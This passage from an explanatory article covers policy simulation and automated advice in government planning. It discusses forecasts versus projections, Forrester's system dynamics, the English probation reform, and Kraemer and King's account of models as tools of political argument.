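# Policy Simulation and Automated Advice in Government Planning

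## What policy models and automated advice are

Policy simulation is the use of computer models to estimate what a government measure would do before anyone adopts it. A finance ministry may use such a model to estimate who would pay under a tax change, and a health agency may use one to estimate how far an epidemic would spread during a vaccination campaign. Automated advice is the broader practice of using software to give officials estimates, recommendations, classifications or summaries, while the officials formally keep the decision. Officials often receive the output of policy models as advice, so the two subjects overlap, although they have different vocabularies and different kinds of failure.

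### The parts of a policy model

A policy model is a formal representation, usually a computer program, that analysts use to estimate what a policy would do. *Models in the Policy Process* (Walker, 1981), a paper from the American research institute RAND, uses the term in much the same way, to mean a model with which an analyst can "evaluate the consequences of alternative decisions" open to a policymaker.

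The inputs of such a model describe the starting point, such as the number of cars that enter a city each day. Its parameters are numbers that set how strongly one thing responds to another, such as how many drivers stay at home when a toll rises by one euro. The analyst first runs the model with no policy change to get a baseline, then changes a rule or a parameter to represent the new policy and runs it again. The difference between the two runs usually matters more than the level of either.

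In *Computational Modelling of Public Policy*, Gilbert, Ahrweiler and colleagues (2018) describe their own model, INFSO-SKIN, in which these parts are easy to see. The European Commission expected to spend about €77 billion on research between 2014 and 2020 through Horizon 2020, and wanted to know how to adapt the rules of the previous programme, Framework 7. The model reproduced the old funding rules, the organisations and projects that had won money, and the networks among them. The modellers first ran it forward with the rules unchanged to get a baseline, then tested the changes the Commission was considering: other themes, other funding instruments, a different total budget, and more small and medium-sized firms. The results informed the design of Horizon 2020, though Gilbert and colleagues admit that by the end the officials who had commissioned the model had a rather poor understanding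 of its purpose.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the non-partisan agency that prepares budget estimates for the US Congress, publishes a ten-year baseline of federal revenue, spending and deficits, which assumes that current laws generally stay in place. According to CBO, Congress uses the baseline as a benchmark to determine whether a proposed law falls under the budget enforcement procedures. *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (Swagel, 2026), the CBO director's testimony to a Senate subcommittee, gave the projected deficit as $1.9 trillion in 2026 and $3.1 trillion in 2036. CBO (2021) warns that the baseline "is not a forecast of future budgetary outcomes". Congress can change the law, and a single act of 2025 added $4.7 trillion to the deficits that CBO had projected at the start of that year.

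### Forecast, projection and scenario

A forecast states what its author expects to happen. A projection states what follows if certain assumptions hold, without claiming that they will. A scenario is one of several descriptions of the future that planners use to test a plan, and it has no probability assigned to it. The same number can be used as a forecast, a projection or part of a scenario.

Take an invented district with 200,000 inhabitants in 2026. Each year it has 2,000 births and 2,400 deaths, and 900 more people move in than move out. Vanella, Deschermeier and Wilke (2020), in *An Overview of Population Projections*, give the accounting rule that demographers apply to such a case, where P is the population at the end of year t, B the births, M the net migration and D the deaths during that year:

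P(t) = P(t − 1) + B(t) + M(t) − D(t)

The district gains 2,000 + 900 − 2,400 = 500 people a year, and so has 205,000 in 2036.

As a projection, the figure means that 205,000 people will live in the district in 2036 if births, deaths and migration stay at these levels. It becomes a forecast when the district's demographer adds that she expects these levels to last, preferably with a range around the number. If the count in 2036 is 197,000, her forecast was 8,000 too high, but the projection is still correct because it is only arithmetic based on the assumed levels. For a scenario exercise, the district council sets 205,000 beside two other futures. In one, the largest employer closes, net migration falls to zero and the population shrinks to 196,000. In the other, a new railway line doubles net migration and the population grows to 214,000. The council then asks whether its plan for schools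 would work in all three futures, without having to decide which is most likely. The range from 196,000 to 214,000 does not indicate how likely the true number is to fall inside it.

Whether a figure is labelled a projection or a forecast determines what critics can hold against its author. An agency that publishes a projection cannot fail in the way a forecaster can. This is convenient for the agency, and others easily forget it. The demographer Nathan Keyfitz saw the problem in the 1970s. Vanella and colleagues quote his remark that a demographer makes a projection and "his reader uses it as a forecast".

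The European Union's population figures show how a scenario can end up being reported as a forecast. Eurostat (2026), the EU's statistical office, describes its projections to 2100 as "what-if" scenarios and publishes six sensitivity tests beside the baseline, including one with no net migration and one with fertility 20% lower from 2034. Eurostat had explicitly said of the previous edition that its projections should not be considered forecasts. Yanatma (2026) reported the new figures for the broadcaster Euronews under the headline *EU population to fall by 12% by 2100*. The article calls the figures projections, but the headline presents them as a forecast.

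Specialists are not much more careful with these terms. Vanella and colleagues complain that the literature fails to separate forecasts clearly from projections, and Eurostat calls its baseline a "scenario". *Anticipating the Future* (2025), a guide to these terms, associates scenarios with strategic planning and challenging assumptions, and forecasts with quantitative estimates from past and current data. Forecasts and projections overlap because, as Vanella and colleagues point out, every forecast from a simulation is also a projection. Both rest on assumptions, but a forecaster also claims that the assumptions are right.

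### Calibration and validation

Calibrating a model means setting its numbers so that it reproduces past data, and validating it means checking it against outcomes that nobody used to build it. If the demographer sets her migration figure from the records of 2006 to 2016, then compares the model's population for 2026 with the actual count, she has done both. If she uses all twenty years to set the figure, a close match with those years shows only that the calibration worked.

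Gilbert and colleagues say that a model must not only match the records but also make technical or scientific sense and suit its intended use. A good historical fit can mislead about whether a model suits its use. Suppose two analysts try to explain why 900 people move to the district each year. In one model people come for jobs, and in the other they come for low rents. For twenty years jobs were plentiful whenever rents were low, so both models reproduce the past equally well. Now the council proposes to build 3,000 subsidised flats, which would lower rents without changing the number of jobs. The jobs model predicts no extra newcomers, and the rents model predicts a great many. The analysts cannot tell from their data which model is right, because jobs and rents in the district have always changed together.

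A policy can also change the behaviour that a parameter summarises. If the council starts paying newcomers a grant, a migration figure from years without one may no longer apply.

Sometimes the available records don't link a policy to its effects. TELL ME, a European-funded project, built a model of an influenza epidemic in which public messages affect whether people vaccinate or protect themselves in other ways. The model was meant to help health communicators compare communication plans. Gilbert and colleagues report that the modellers at first believed the necessary data existed, but found none that connected an intervention with changes in individual behaviour. They eventually recommended the model for teaching, testing theory and deciding what data to collect, which are reasonable uses but much more modest than choosing a plan for a real epidemic.

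Gilbert and colleagues conclude that models can rarely forecast a specific value at a specific date, because social processes depend on chance, their own history and feedback, and outside events that the model leaves out can disrupt them. They think a model can more often indicate the direction of a change, or whether some event will occur. They consider it even more valuable to find that certain outcomes cannot happen under the model's assumptions.

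### The main families of model

Macroeconometric models are sets of equations, estimated from past data, that link totals such as output, prices and employment. Microsimulation applies policy rules to a sample of people or households and adds up the results, which makes it useful for working out who gains and loses from a change in taxes or benefits. System dynamics models represent a system as stocks, flows and feedback loops and simulate its changes step by step, often over decades.

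An agent-based model contains many separate actors that follow rules and interact. In one that the British government used during the 2007 foot-and-mouth outbreak, the actors are farms, and the disease spreads among them. An early-warning classifier sorts countries or regions by their estimated risk of an event such as civil war, based on patterns in earlier cases. A language-model simulation uses a language model (the kind of program behind a chatbot) to produce the answers or actions of simulated people, such as their replies to a survey about a new tax.

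These families differ in how much an outsider can inspect. An economist can read a tax microsimulation rule by rule and object to a particular line. Because nobody can read a language model this way, its users have to judge it mainly by comparing its output with what real people said or did.

### Between a calculation and a decision

A spreadsheet that adds up a budget is a calculating tool, because the official chooses the formula and can follow each step. Software that stops a benefit payment with no official involved makes an automated decision. Automated advice lies between the two. It contains choices the official did not make, such as which migration figure to assume or which pages of a long report to leave out of a summary, but nothing happens until she acts on it.

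Walker put the "decision support systems" of his day, which linked a database to a set of policy models, in this middle position. "The idea is not to automate the decision process", he wrote; policymakers were to combine the results with their own knowledge of whatever the models left out. Almost forty years later, Gilbert and colleagues similarly say that a policy model can and should only add information to the process.

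How close advice comes to a decision depends partly on its form. Walker contrasts decision analysis with scorecards as ways of presenting results. In decision analysis, the analyst puts a number on every consequence of each option, weights the numbers, combines them into a single score for each option and ranks the options by score. A scorecard lists each consequence in its own units, and the policymaker weighs them. A RAND study of flood protection for a Dutch estuary used a scorecard to compare a dam, a storm surge barrier and higher dikes, with separate rows for matters as different as hectares of land and visits to the beach. A single score would still have been advice, but its weights would have fixed the trade-offs before the policymaker saw the options, even if the analyst had taken the weights from her.

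The time available to make a decision also matters. Walker's examples of decision support include the New York City Fire Department's dispatching software, which helped dispatchers decide quickly how many fire companies to send to an alarm, and which ones. A dispatcher in that position still makes the decision but has very little time to question the advice.

### Relying, deferring and depending

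Suppose an official in the invented district has one estimate, 205,000 residents in 2036, and must decide whether to buy land for a new school.

She relies on the estimate if she treats it as one reason among others, knows roughly how good it is, and would drop it if the evidence went against it. She might check how far off the software's past estimates were, or ask where the figure of 900 newcomers came from. She defers to the estimate if she lets it replace her own judgement, for example by buying simply because the software gives 205,000. Deference can be sensible, since someone with no training in demography will often do better to follow a well-tested estimate than to guess.

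But suppose the largest employer announced its closure last week, and the software's data are a year old. If she has read the news and still buys the land because of the 205,000 figure, she shows automation bias, which means following automated advice despite available evidence that it is wrong. A different fault, selective adherence, is following advice more readily because it agrees with what one already believes. She would show it if she accepted 205,000 at once because she always wanted the school, but would have sent 196,000 back for checking.

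Dependence is a condition of the organisation and has little to do with the official's attitude. The education department depends on the software once it can no longer check the estimate, replace it or do without it, for example because its last demographer has retired and a contractor owns the code. The official may then distrust the estimate of 205,000 and still have to use it. A department can rely on an estimate every day without depending on it if someone on its staff could work it out another way.

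### From operations research to language models

Walker traces policy modelling to the Second World War. By the end of the war, some 700 scientists had taken part in studies of military operations, which were called operations research. Industry then adopted the methods for stock control and production planning, and civilian government followed about ten years later. In the late 1960s analysts began to model the dispatch of fire engines, police patrol areas and hospital admissions for state and local governments. In *The Systems Approach and Public Policy*, also from RAND, Quade (1969) argued that the approach had succeeded in defence and business because goals there were limited and authority was central, and that it needed reform before it could be useful in government.

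Federal modelling grew in the 1970s. The Congressional Budget Act of 1974 created CBO and required the annual report that contains the baseline. That same year, the Federal Energy Administration published its *Project Independence Report*, which Walker cites as an example of comprehensive modelling for high-level policymakers. In *Models in the Policy Process* (1976), Greenberger, Crenson and Crissey examined models of city services, the national economy and the world. They found that designers and sponsors generally thought the use of models in government had fallen short of expectations. Walker's description of a typical early project helps to explain why. The analyst met the policymaker briefly at the start, went away to build a large model that hardly anyone else understood, and came back with a report that went unused.

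Walker expected computer terminals in policymakers' own offices to change this. In 1981 he imagined officials holding a kind of conversation with a set of linked models through a "simple, forgiving, English-like command language". Since about 2023, officials in ministries have been getting summaries, drafts and recommendations from language models that accept ordinary English. Walker's command language was meant to pass questions to documented policy models, but a language model can produce a fluent answer without using any policy model, and the official who reads it may have no way to tell.

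People who study or use policy models and automated advice hold three broad views of their value. Advocates say simulation improves decisions because officials can find a policy's faults on a computer before the public has to live with them. Others see models mainly as tools for political argument, which ministries and their opponents commission or select to support positions they already hold. Critics fear that relying on models and automated advice will replace officials' own judgement until they can no longer make decisions without them. One person could consistently hold all three views about different models or ministries.

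## The case for simulating a policy before adopting it

Advocates of policy simulation often begin with a comparison to engineering. Space agencies simulate moon flights before launching them, and manufacturers test prototypes of new appliances before selling them. Jay Forrester, a professor at the management school of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked why governments do not test their laws in the same way. *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems* (Forrester, 1971) develops an argument he had presented to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives in October 1970.

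### Forrester's argument

Forrester started from feedback, in which the effects of an action change the conditions that prompted it. Suppose a city builds cheap flats to relieve overcrowding. The flats attract people from elsewhere, the newcomers compete for the same jobs, incomes fall, and the city comes under pressure to build more cheap flats. A city contains many such loops, and they are nonlinear, meaning that doubling a cause need not double its effect. Forrester believed that "the human mind is not adapted to interpreting how social systems behave", since nothing in human evolution had required the skill.

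Officials who distrust computer models cannot avoid using models, he argued, because their own picture of the city is one. "The question is only a choice among alternative models," he wrote. People carry in their heads only a few ideas about how a city's parts affect each other. These mental models are vague, and they shift during a conversation. Two people may agree on a housing programme and never find out that they hold quite different assumptions about why it would work.

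A written model has two advantages. Other people can read its assumptions and dispute them, and a computer can work out what the assumptions imply together. Forrester thought the second advantage was much more important. He described building a model from one person's beliefs and revising it until that person accepted every assumption. The simulated system then usually behaved differently than the person had expected. He concluded that people were mostly right about how the parts of a system worked but much less reliable about what the parts would do together. For the same reason, he thought governments had enough data but lacked ways to reason from it.

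Critics usually objected that nobody knew enough about society to model it. Forrester replied by asking how, if we know too little to model a city, we can know enough to redesign it by passing laws. This is a strong answer to a government that intends to act at once on a hunch, but a weaker one to a government willing to try the policy in one district first or make changes in small steps, since neither requires predicting how the whole system will behave. A computer also guarantees only that the conclusions follow from the assumptions. Forrester did not estimate his models statistically from past data, and he conceded that such a model is only as good as the expertise behind it.

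Jay Forrester's model of an American city shows both the strength and the weakness of simulating a policy. He developed it with John Collins, a former mayor of Boston who came to MIT in 1968, and used it to test four programmes for poor inner-city areas: jobs, training, federal aid and low-cost housing. In the model, all four ranged from useless to harmful. Cheap housing drew in more poor people than the area had jobs for, and it occupied land that employers could have used. This result depends heavily on the assumption that people keep moving into an area until it is no more attractive than anywhere else. Under that assumption, no local programme can help a city's poor for long. A reader who thinks that poor families move less readily can say exactly where she disagrees, which she could not do with a mayor's hunch. But running the model again would not settle the matter, because she would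 need evidence about migration. Researchers at MIT later used the same method for World3, a model of the whole world's population and resources.

### Experiments in a virtual world

Almost half a century later, Nigel Gilbert and colleagues compared simulation with its main alternative, trying the policy on a small scale. They point out that a government that adopts an untested policy is running an experiment anyway, on everyone at once and with a single design. A pilot limits the damage a bad policy can do. If officials assign the policy at random, as in a randomised controlled trial, they can also estimate its effect. But pilots are slow and expensive, and a policy that works in one town may fail in another. Withholding a benefit from the comparison group may be unfair, and a scheme open to everyone has no comparison group. Officials may also learn that a policy worked without learning why.

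With a model, analysts can change one rule while holding everything else constant, look decades ahead, and then start again with another design. Gilbert and colleagues say that when the stakes are high and the setting is complex, "it would be unethical not to" use a model.

Their most persuasive example concerns foot-and-mouth disease. After the 2001 outbreak, the British government banned farmers from moving livestock off a farm for 20 days after any animal arrived there. This standstill caused farmers serious trouble, and in September 2002 the government commissioned a study of its costs and benefits, to be ready early the next year. The modellers had little data on animal movements, so they built a simple model with help from as many experts as they could involve. They found that the size of an outbreak depended much more on how quickly the disease was detected than on the length of the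 standstill. The government cut the standstill to six days in return for commitments from the livestock industry. A pilot could hardly have answered this question, because it would have required deliberately starting an outbreak.

In later work on licences to take water from English rivers, modellers simulated a river basin's licence holders day by day under several proposed reforms. They found many effects nobody had anticipated, often unwelcome ones, and officials improved the reforms as a result. Gilbert and colleagues credit part of the benefit to officials having to state their reforms precisely enough to be programmed, before there were any results.

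These accounts come from people who build such models. They describe how a model changed a decision, which is easier to establish than whether the decision turned out better. The comparison with pilots is also slightly too favorable to models. Analysts can hold everything else constant in a simulation because they have left most of the world out of it. If something they left out matters, officials may discover it in a pilot but not in the simulation.

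Kenneth Kraemer and John King, two American scholars of computing in government, call the view that better analysis leads to better decisions "managerial." This view assumes that officials want to know whether a policy will work and have time to find out.

### Laura Gilbert and the probation reform

Laura Gilbert (2026) argues in *How AI can transform policymaking* that policies almost always fail because "nobody asked the questions that would have highlighted potential flaws", least of all of the people who would have to deliver them. She has worked in the British government, and recalls watching policy "created overnight by four blokes from the same school" in Downing Street, to be announced the next morning. In 2022, for example, the Ministry of Justice told prison staff to stop calling prisoners "residents". Gilbert admits that she can find no study showing that the word reduces reoffending,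 but objects that nobody weighed sixty years of research on how labels affect offenders before issuing the order. A literature search would have been enough for that, without a simulation.

Her main case is Transforming Rehabilitation, a reform of probation (the supervision of offenders in the community) in England and Wales. In 2014 the ministry split the service between a public body, which kept the high-risk offenders, and 21 regional companies, which took the rest. Eight mainly private contractors took over these companies in February 2015, and their pay depended partly on how far reoffending fell. The ministry expected to pay them up to £3.7 billion by 2022 and forecast net benefits to society of £10.4 billion. In 2018 it decided to end the contracts 14 months early. *Transforming Rehabilitation* (2019), a review by the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament,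 concluded that the reform had been poor value for money.

The audit supports Gilbert's overall verdict, but several of her details need correcting. She writes that early termination cost taxpayers a further £467 million. The National Audit Office attributes at least £171 million of that to termination and the other £296 million to the ministry's earlier changes to keep the companies in business. Because the companies had much less work than planned, the ministry was still expected to spend only £2.3 billion in total. Gilbert also says that the ministry went ahead over the objections of the Public Accounts Committee, a committee of MPs, which warned in 2016 that the payment model could not work. *Ministry of Justice must not lose focus on reducing reoffending costs* (2016), the committee's summary of its report, came out 19 months after the contractors had taken over. In it, the MPs complained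 of barriers to innovation and gaps in the data, but they did not call the payment model unworkable. According to Clinks (2019), which represents charities in the justice system, the committee did conclude in 2019 that payment by results was wrong for probation.

Gilbert's phrase "without a pilot" is fair to the reform as a whole, but not to its central idea, payment by results, which the ministry had tried in Doncaster and Peterborough prisons. The ministry signed the national contracts in December 2014, and weaker results for a second group of prisoners arrived in April 2015. Even so, the National Audit Office's *Transforming Rehabilitation* (2016) describes the falls in reconviction in these pilots as broadly similar to those in the business case. The pilots therefore did not contradict the forecast, but they tested a different arrangement. The whole payment depended on results at Peterborough,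 compared with only about a tenth in the national contracts.

Nobody can say how much of the £10.4 billion, if any, the reform delivered. Between 2011 and March 2017, the share of offenders who reoffended fell from 30.6% to 28.1%, while the average number of reoffences per reoffender rose by 22%, from 3.3 to 4.0. Gilbert says that the rise outweighed the fall. Multiplying the figures gives about 101 reoffences per 100 offenders at the start and about 112 at the end, so in that sense she is right. But the total number of reoffences fell by about 33,800 because there were fewer offenders. All these figures include people who were not supervised by any probation service, and they begin four years before the contractors arrived. In the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2019), Richard Heaton, the ministry's most senior official, attributed part of the rise to a growing proportion of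 habitual offenders among those coming before the courts.

### Too little modelling, or too much faith in a model?

The ministry's analysts forecast that the new incentives would cut the reoffending rate by 3.7 percentage points, against 1.1 points if the companies stayed in public ownership. They valued each reoffender avoided at more than £100,000, which produced the billions in the business case. The Treasury approved an outline of the case in September 2013. Dunton (2019), in *Blame for multimillion-pound probation failings 'goes beyond MoJ'*, reports that MPs later held the Treasury and the Cabinet Office partly responsible for the failure.

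The National Audit Office's figures show how far the main assumptions were from what followed:

| | Assumed at the outset | Outcome or later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the share of offenders who reoffend | 3.7 points over the contracts | 2.5 points from 2011 to March 2017, among all offenders |
| Shortfall in paid work | 2% | 16% to 48% after two years |
| Share of the companies' costs that is fixed | 20% | 77% |
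| Companies' total result over the contracts | £269 million profit | £294 million loss |

The errors about work and costs did the most damage together. Suppose a hypothetical company expects income and costs of £100 million each, but its work and income fall by 30%. If 20% of its costs are fixed, they drop to £76 million and it loses £6 million. If 77% are fixed, they drop only to about £93 million and it loses £23 million. An analyst could have worked this out in an hour with a spreadsheet, but only if someone had asked about a 30% fall.

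Some of the shortfall came from the kind of feedback Forrester described. Courts had little confidence in the companies, and the National Audit Office considers this part of why they passed fewer community sentences. Fewer sentences meant less income, so the companies invested less in their services, which is unlikely to have restored the courts' confidence. The reform had also introduced a new kind of court requirement that earned the companies no separate fee, and as it spread, courts made less use of programmes that did. A model that linked sentencing, income and the quality of services might have predicted this spiral. This is the best support that Transforming Rehabilitation offers for simulation, though it relies partly on hindsight. The ministry believes it could not have foreseen a fall on this scale, and a modeller in 2013 might also have failed to include the judges' behaviour.

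Heaton told the MPs that the ministry's reoffending forecast contained what now looked like "optimism bias", encouraged by excitement about the prison pilots. Michael Spurr, who ran the prison and probation service and sat on the reform's programme board, said the board knew the risks and thought it had enough evidence to proceed. "We were wrong about that," he told the committee. The aim was to finish the reform before the 2015 election. Heaton thought another year, with the new companies running in shadow form, would have exposed the mistake about fixed costs.

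On this evidence, the ministry modelled work and costs in too little detail, but its larger mistake was to act on numbers it had hardly tested. A more detailed simulation with the same assumptions would have produced much the same figure of £10.4 billion. The ministry could have found two of the worst faults in the design without a model: data on reoffending took two years to arrive, and nobody could attribute a change in reoffending to a particular company.

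### What governments now use

Most of the AI tools that governments have recently adopted for policy work read and sort text, and few simulate anything. Britain's Consult, developed in-house by civil servants, sorts the public's responses to official consultations into themes. According to government figures reported in Stokel-Walker's *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (2026), Consult processed more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in around two hours at a cost of £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. The government's claim that use on this scale across departments could save 75,000 days of work a year is an extrapolation, not a measured saving.

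If the experts spent only 22 hours, they averaged about 1.6 seconds per response, so they must have checked the themes or a sample. Whether that is enough depends on how often the software misplaces a response, and especially on whether it loses objections that only a few well-informed people raise. Ruth Fox, director of the Hansard Society, told Stokel-Walker that people still have to check that the themes are accurate. Faster sorting is also unlikely to have saved the probation reform. The ministry opened a consultation on it in January 2013 and published its response that May. According to Gilbert, the probation staff objected and the ministry carried on.

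Policy Atlas, from the British innovation charity Nesta, finds and summarises research on a policy question, including what other countries have tried. *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?* (Policy Atlas and Kanders, 2026) reports that 40 people at Britain's health department and ten at the Cabinet Office have tried it in pilots so far. One research officer at the health department said the tool had saved a great deal of time in finding evidence, but that understanding and weighing it took as long as before. The tool could still improve decisions by giving officials more options to consider, since former officials told Nesta that departments tend to start from a few familiar ones. Nesta has only interviews, usage data and users' comments, which can show whether officials find the tool helpful but not whether it has improved their advice.

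Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation is testing something closer to Forrester's idea. According to *Майбутнє без помилок* ("A Future without Mistakes"), a report by the Ukrainian news outlet 24tv.ua, AI software analyses government decisions and produces a table of their likely effects. The table names who would gain, such as the state, an industrial group or a particular business, and rates the effect on citizens and businesses as positive, neutral or negative. Under the plan, the prime minister and the speaker of parliament would receive such a brief before approving any decision or bill. The ministry stresses that a person keeps the final say. The software is not yet fully reliable, and 24tv.ua gives no figures for its accuracy. Even if the ratings were accurate, officials would also need to be able to read the assumptions behind them, change those assumptions and run the analysis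 again to get what Forrester valued in a written model.

A department can easily measure the time a tool saves. To find out whether the tool improves decisions, it would have to give the same question to teams with and without the tool and have assessors grade the advice without knowing which team wrote it, or follow the resulting policies for years. None of the figures for these three tools comes from such a test. The saved time may still do some good if officials spend it weighing the evidence or calling a few probation officers, but a minister facing an election could just as easily use it to announce the policy sooner.

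## The view that models are tools of political argument

*Computer-Based Models for Policy Making* (Kraemer and King, 1986) describes a "political" view of models alongside the managerial one. On this view, government decisions create winners and losers, so people in government will use any information that helps their side, including a model's output. An official uses a model politically if she runs it to delay a decision, to justify one she has already made, or to attack a proposal by showing only one side of it. Kraemer and King reached this view while trying to answer a question about Germany.

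### A puzzle from West Germany

In 1977 a group at a West German national laboratory asked the two Americans why federal agencies in the United States used policy models so routinely. The group had been building similar models for German ministries, and *Models, Facts, and the Policy Process* (King and Kraemer, 1992) describes the result as "dismal failure". Its best model, BAFPLAN, was a microsimulation that predicted how many students would take up the national student-aid programme. It worked well technically, but the response was lukewarm. Since the American models were similar in design and probably no better, the Germans supposed that the Americans had found a better way of introducing models to their intended users. This would have surprised many Americans, and Walker, writing a few years later, thought that twenty years of modelling for public policy had not been very successful.

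From 1978 to 1981, Kraemer and King made detailed case studies of the macroeconometric model sold by Data Resources, Inc. (DRI), a private firm, and of TRIM and MATH, two closely related microsimulations of welfare programmes. They chose only models that had become part of an agency's routine work. They first interviewed the developers, who named the users. The users then named other analysts, agency heads and politicians to interview. Kraemer and King also talked to academics and former insiders with no current stake in the models.

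King and Kraemer were surprised that the way the Americans introduced their models explained very little about why the models were used. Agencies and politicians used models because the results helped them in disputes over which policy to follow, which party should get the credit and which agency should get the money. King and Kraemer call this "datawars".

The food stamp programme, which helps poor households buy food, shows how a model could spread. When the number of recipients rose sharply in 1974 and 1975, critics in the press, Congress and the president's budget office attacked the programme with figures that the Food and Nutrition Service, which ran it, could not match. The agency paid for a food stamp module for MATH to estimate the total cost of a reform and how much money each congressional district would lose, which members of Congress cared about. Once an agency had a model of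 its programme, its rivals had a strong reason to get one too.

In West Germany, the central bank and the federal statistics office tightly controlled technical advice. Both had a reputation for political neutrality, which they risked losing if they took sides in a dispute and lost. As a result, models were seldom used in disputes serious enough for anyone to need them.

This explanation is plausible, but the study supports it less well for Germany than for the United States, because Kraemer and King looked at BAFPLAN only informally. They also left failed American models out of their sample, so they could learn how people used successful models but not whether those models were more politically useful than the ones agencies abandoned. Their 1986 article, which is more cautious than the later paper, concludes that a model will eventually lose its political value if it proves no better than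 guesswork.

### Rival models and shared models

Kraemer and King use "counter-modelling" for the practice of acquiring a different model from the one an opponent uses. When the House Agriculture Committee was considering changes to food stamps in 1976, its conservative members said that the MATH model had a liberal bias, so the committee built its own simple forecasting model. The committee wanted to avoid a fight among its members, which makes this an odd example of warfare. But it shows that a reputation for bias, fair or not, can make a model useless in a debate. Kraemer and King even found people who liked a model's supposed bias but avoided the model because they expected their opponents to discredit the results.

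The National Academies describe a later check of MATH, which found that the model had apparently underestimated the impact of the 1977 food stamp law. The law ended a rule that made households pay for part of their stamps. Nobody knew how many more households would join once the stamps were free, so the analysts had to assume a number. The underestimate could have been an honest mistake, though conservatives might see it as evidence for their suspicion.

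The Claremont model of 1981 fits the term better. The incoming Reagan administration believed that lower tax rates would greatly increase output, a theory known as supply-side economics. The administration's opponents kept using the Keynesian models that dominated Washington to predict disaster. Jodie Allen, a deputy assistant secretary of labor, had observed that "some numbers beat no numbers every time," which made ideology alone a poor answer. The administration's analysts therefore promoted a supply-side model by the California economist John Rutledge. *Supply-Side Economics*, from the research centre CLU CERF, reports that the president's budget office hired Rutledge's institute to prepare the administration's economic forecast.

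According to King and Kraemer, economists on both sides soon dismissed the Claremont model as incomplete and naive. The administration's first budget projected a deficit of $45 billion for fiscal 1982, but the actual deficit was $128 billion. The budget director, David Stockman, conceded in a December 1981 interview that "none of us really understands what's going on" with the numbers (reprinted in part in the Los Angeles Times' *He Had a Word for It*). The law professor Timothy Muris defends the plan in *Ronald Reagan And The Rise Of Large Deficits* (2000), pointing out that the projections available in early 1981 showed massive surpluses ahead, so cutting taxes and balancing the budget looked possible at the time. Even on his account, the Claremont model gave the administration some numbers to support its case but did little to help it foresee the deficit.

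Better supply-side models followed. *An Econometric Model Incorporating The Supply-Side Effects of Economic Policy* (Evans, 1981) presented one with separate estimates for productivity, investment and the labour market, and the big commercial firms added conservative assumptions to their own products. Meanwhile, the administration kept the older models it had been expected to abolish, because its officials had found that they needed copies of their opponents' models to anticipate attacks.

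In "accountability modelling", the opposite of counter-modelling, an agency adopts its rival's model to check the rival's figures. CBO, the budget office of Congress, gave this as one of its reasons for adopting MATH and TRIM, which the executive's health and welfare department used. In 1977 CBO also ran that department's KGB model on President Carter's welfare plan. Sharing a model rules out differences between models as a cause of disagreement about a bill's cost, so the agencies can trace the disagreement to a particular input, such as the share of eligible families expected to apply.

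### What models add to a political fight

King and Kraemer think that models improve political argument in three ways. If models only helped each side argue its case, every side would have to keep buying them and nobody would learn anything from them.

A model exposes its builders' assumptions, including their choice of what to leave out. Forrester also valued this, but he imagined a modeller patiently questioning one person about his beliefs, whereas King and Kraemer rely on the opponents' wish to win. For example, an opposition party with a copy of the Ministry of Justice's probation model would have had a strong reason to test a 30% fall in the companies' work.

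A model also makes it harder to bluff. Suppose an analyst wants a tax cut to appear to pay for itself, so they raise the number that sets how much more people work when taxes fall. The same change may cause the model to produce an implausible working week. An opponent who can run the model will find the altered number and ask about it.

Finally, politicians can use a model to learn what not to do. King and Kraemer's evidence is the US Treasury's Personal Income Tax Model, a microsimulation built on a sample of 50,000 tax returns. Analysts adjusted incomes, deductions and other figures in the sample to represent a future year. In 1980 the Treasury ran the model nearly 1,500 times, or about six times every working day. Most of the requests came from members of the administration or Congress who wanted to change part of the tax law. They used the model to find out whether a proposal would embarrass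 them, for instance because a new tax would cost more to collect than it brought in.

The Treasury's tax model is the best evidence that politicians want to know what a policy would do, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea of datawars. Kraemer and King measured success mainly by use, and they thought this model might be the most heavily used policy model in the world. Yet only the Treasury ran it, and Kraemer and King say that the narrow role of such models often protected them from political battles. Politicians of all parties seem to have valued it as a private check before public debate. Political usefulness explains the spread of DRI and MATH from one agency to its rivals much better than it explains the tax model's 1,500 runs.

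The warnings did not always have an effect. The tax model correctly forecast that the Reagan tax cuts would reduce revenue, but both parties wanted to claim tax reform as their own, and the forecasts made no difference. Paul Craig Roberts, who served in Reagan's Treasury, recalls in a memoir from the Independent Institute that the Treasury's conventional revenue forecast showed the coming deficits, while the budget office's high inflation forecast hid them. Roberts was a partisan in that dispute, but on this point he agrees with King and Kraemer. They add that a model based on existing behaviour is unlikely to predict the results of a radical change. They take comfort in the rarity of radical reforms, but these are also the reforms with which a government can do the most damage.

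Models worked better in the political process over food stamp reform. The National Academies' *The Search for Useful Information* reports that between 1975 and 1977 the Food and Nutrition Service used the MATH model to estimate the costs and effects of at least 200 versions of the reform. Congress used the tables of gainers and losers to adjust the administration's bill to its own priorities on regions, income limits and incentives to work. Members were looking after their districts, so this use was political, but they also learned what each version would do. The National Academies admit that politicians often consult such information to justify a decision they have already made, but reject as "completely unfounded" the idea that it is only for show. They are more worried about politicians who trust the numbers too much. Legislators repeatedly asked for runs to compare small changes for small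 groups, though the data were often inadequate to distinguish between the options.

### Who can afford a model, and who can look inside it?

King and Kraemer want every side in a debate to have models, and they say modelling succeeds only when every side does. In the years they studied, few groups could afford them. CBO reportedly spent more than $1 million on DRI's services in 1980, and an agency needed about two years to train its staff to run MATH without help. A charity representing food stamp recipients could not easily have done either.

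Even government departments could lose the ability to maintain their models. At the health and welfare department's planning office, the budget for research and modelling fell by 86% in real terms between 1980 and 1988, according to the National Academies. Congress and the administration still demanded estimates, so the analysts kept using models with old software and relationships that they rarely updated. King and Kraemer say that modelling came through the Reagan years stronger than before. That may be true of how much models were used, but politicians who need an estimate for next week's debate have little reason to pay for data that will take five years to improve.

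King and Kraemer propose that philanthropists or the state should pay for modelling on behalf of groups that lack it. This sometimes happens. Mathematica, the firm behind MATH, ran a later version of the model for the Pew Charitable Trusts to estimate how proposed cuts and other changes to food stamps would affect recipients. This gave recipients some estimates to use in the debate, though the foundation chose which questions to study.

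Models were also harder to inspect than the theory requires. *Federal Agency Use of Computer Modeling and Decision Analytic Support*, a survey of federal practice from the same period, called the means of finding and getting access to important models "incomplete and inadequate". A model's owner can still bluff if opponents cannot get access to the model and expose its assumptions.

### The trouble with having no arbiter

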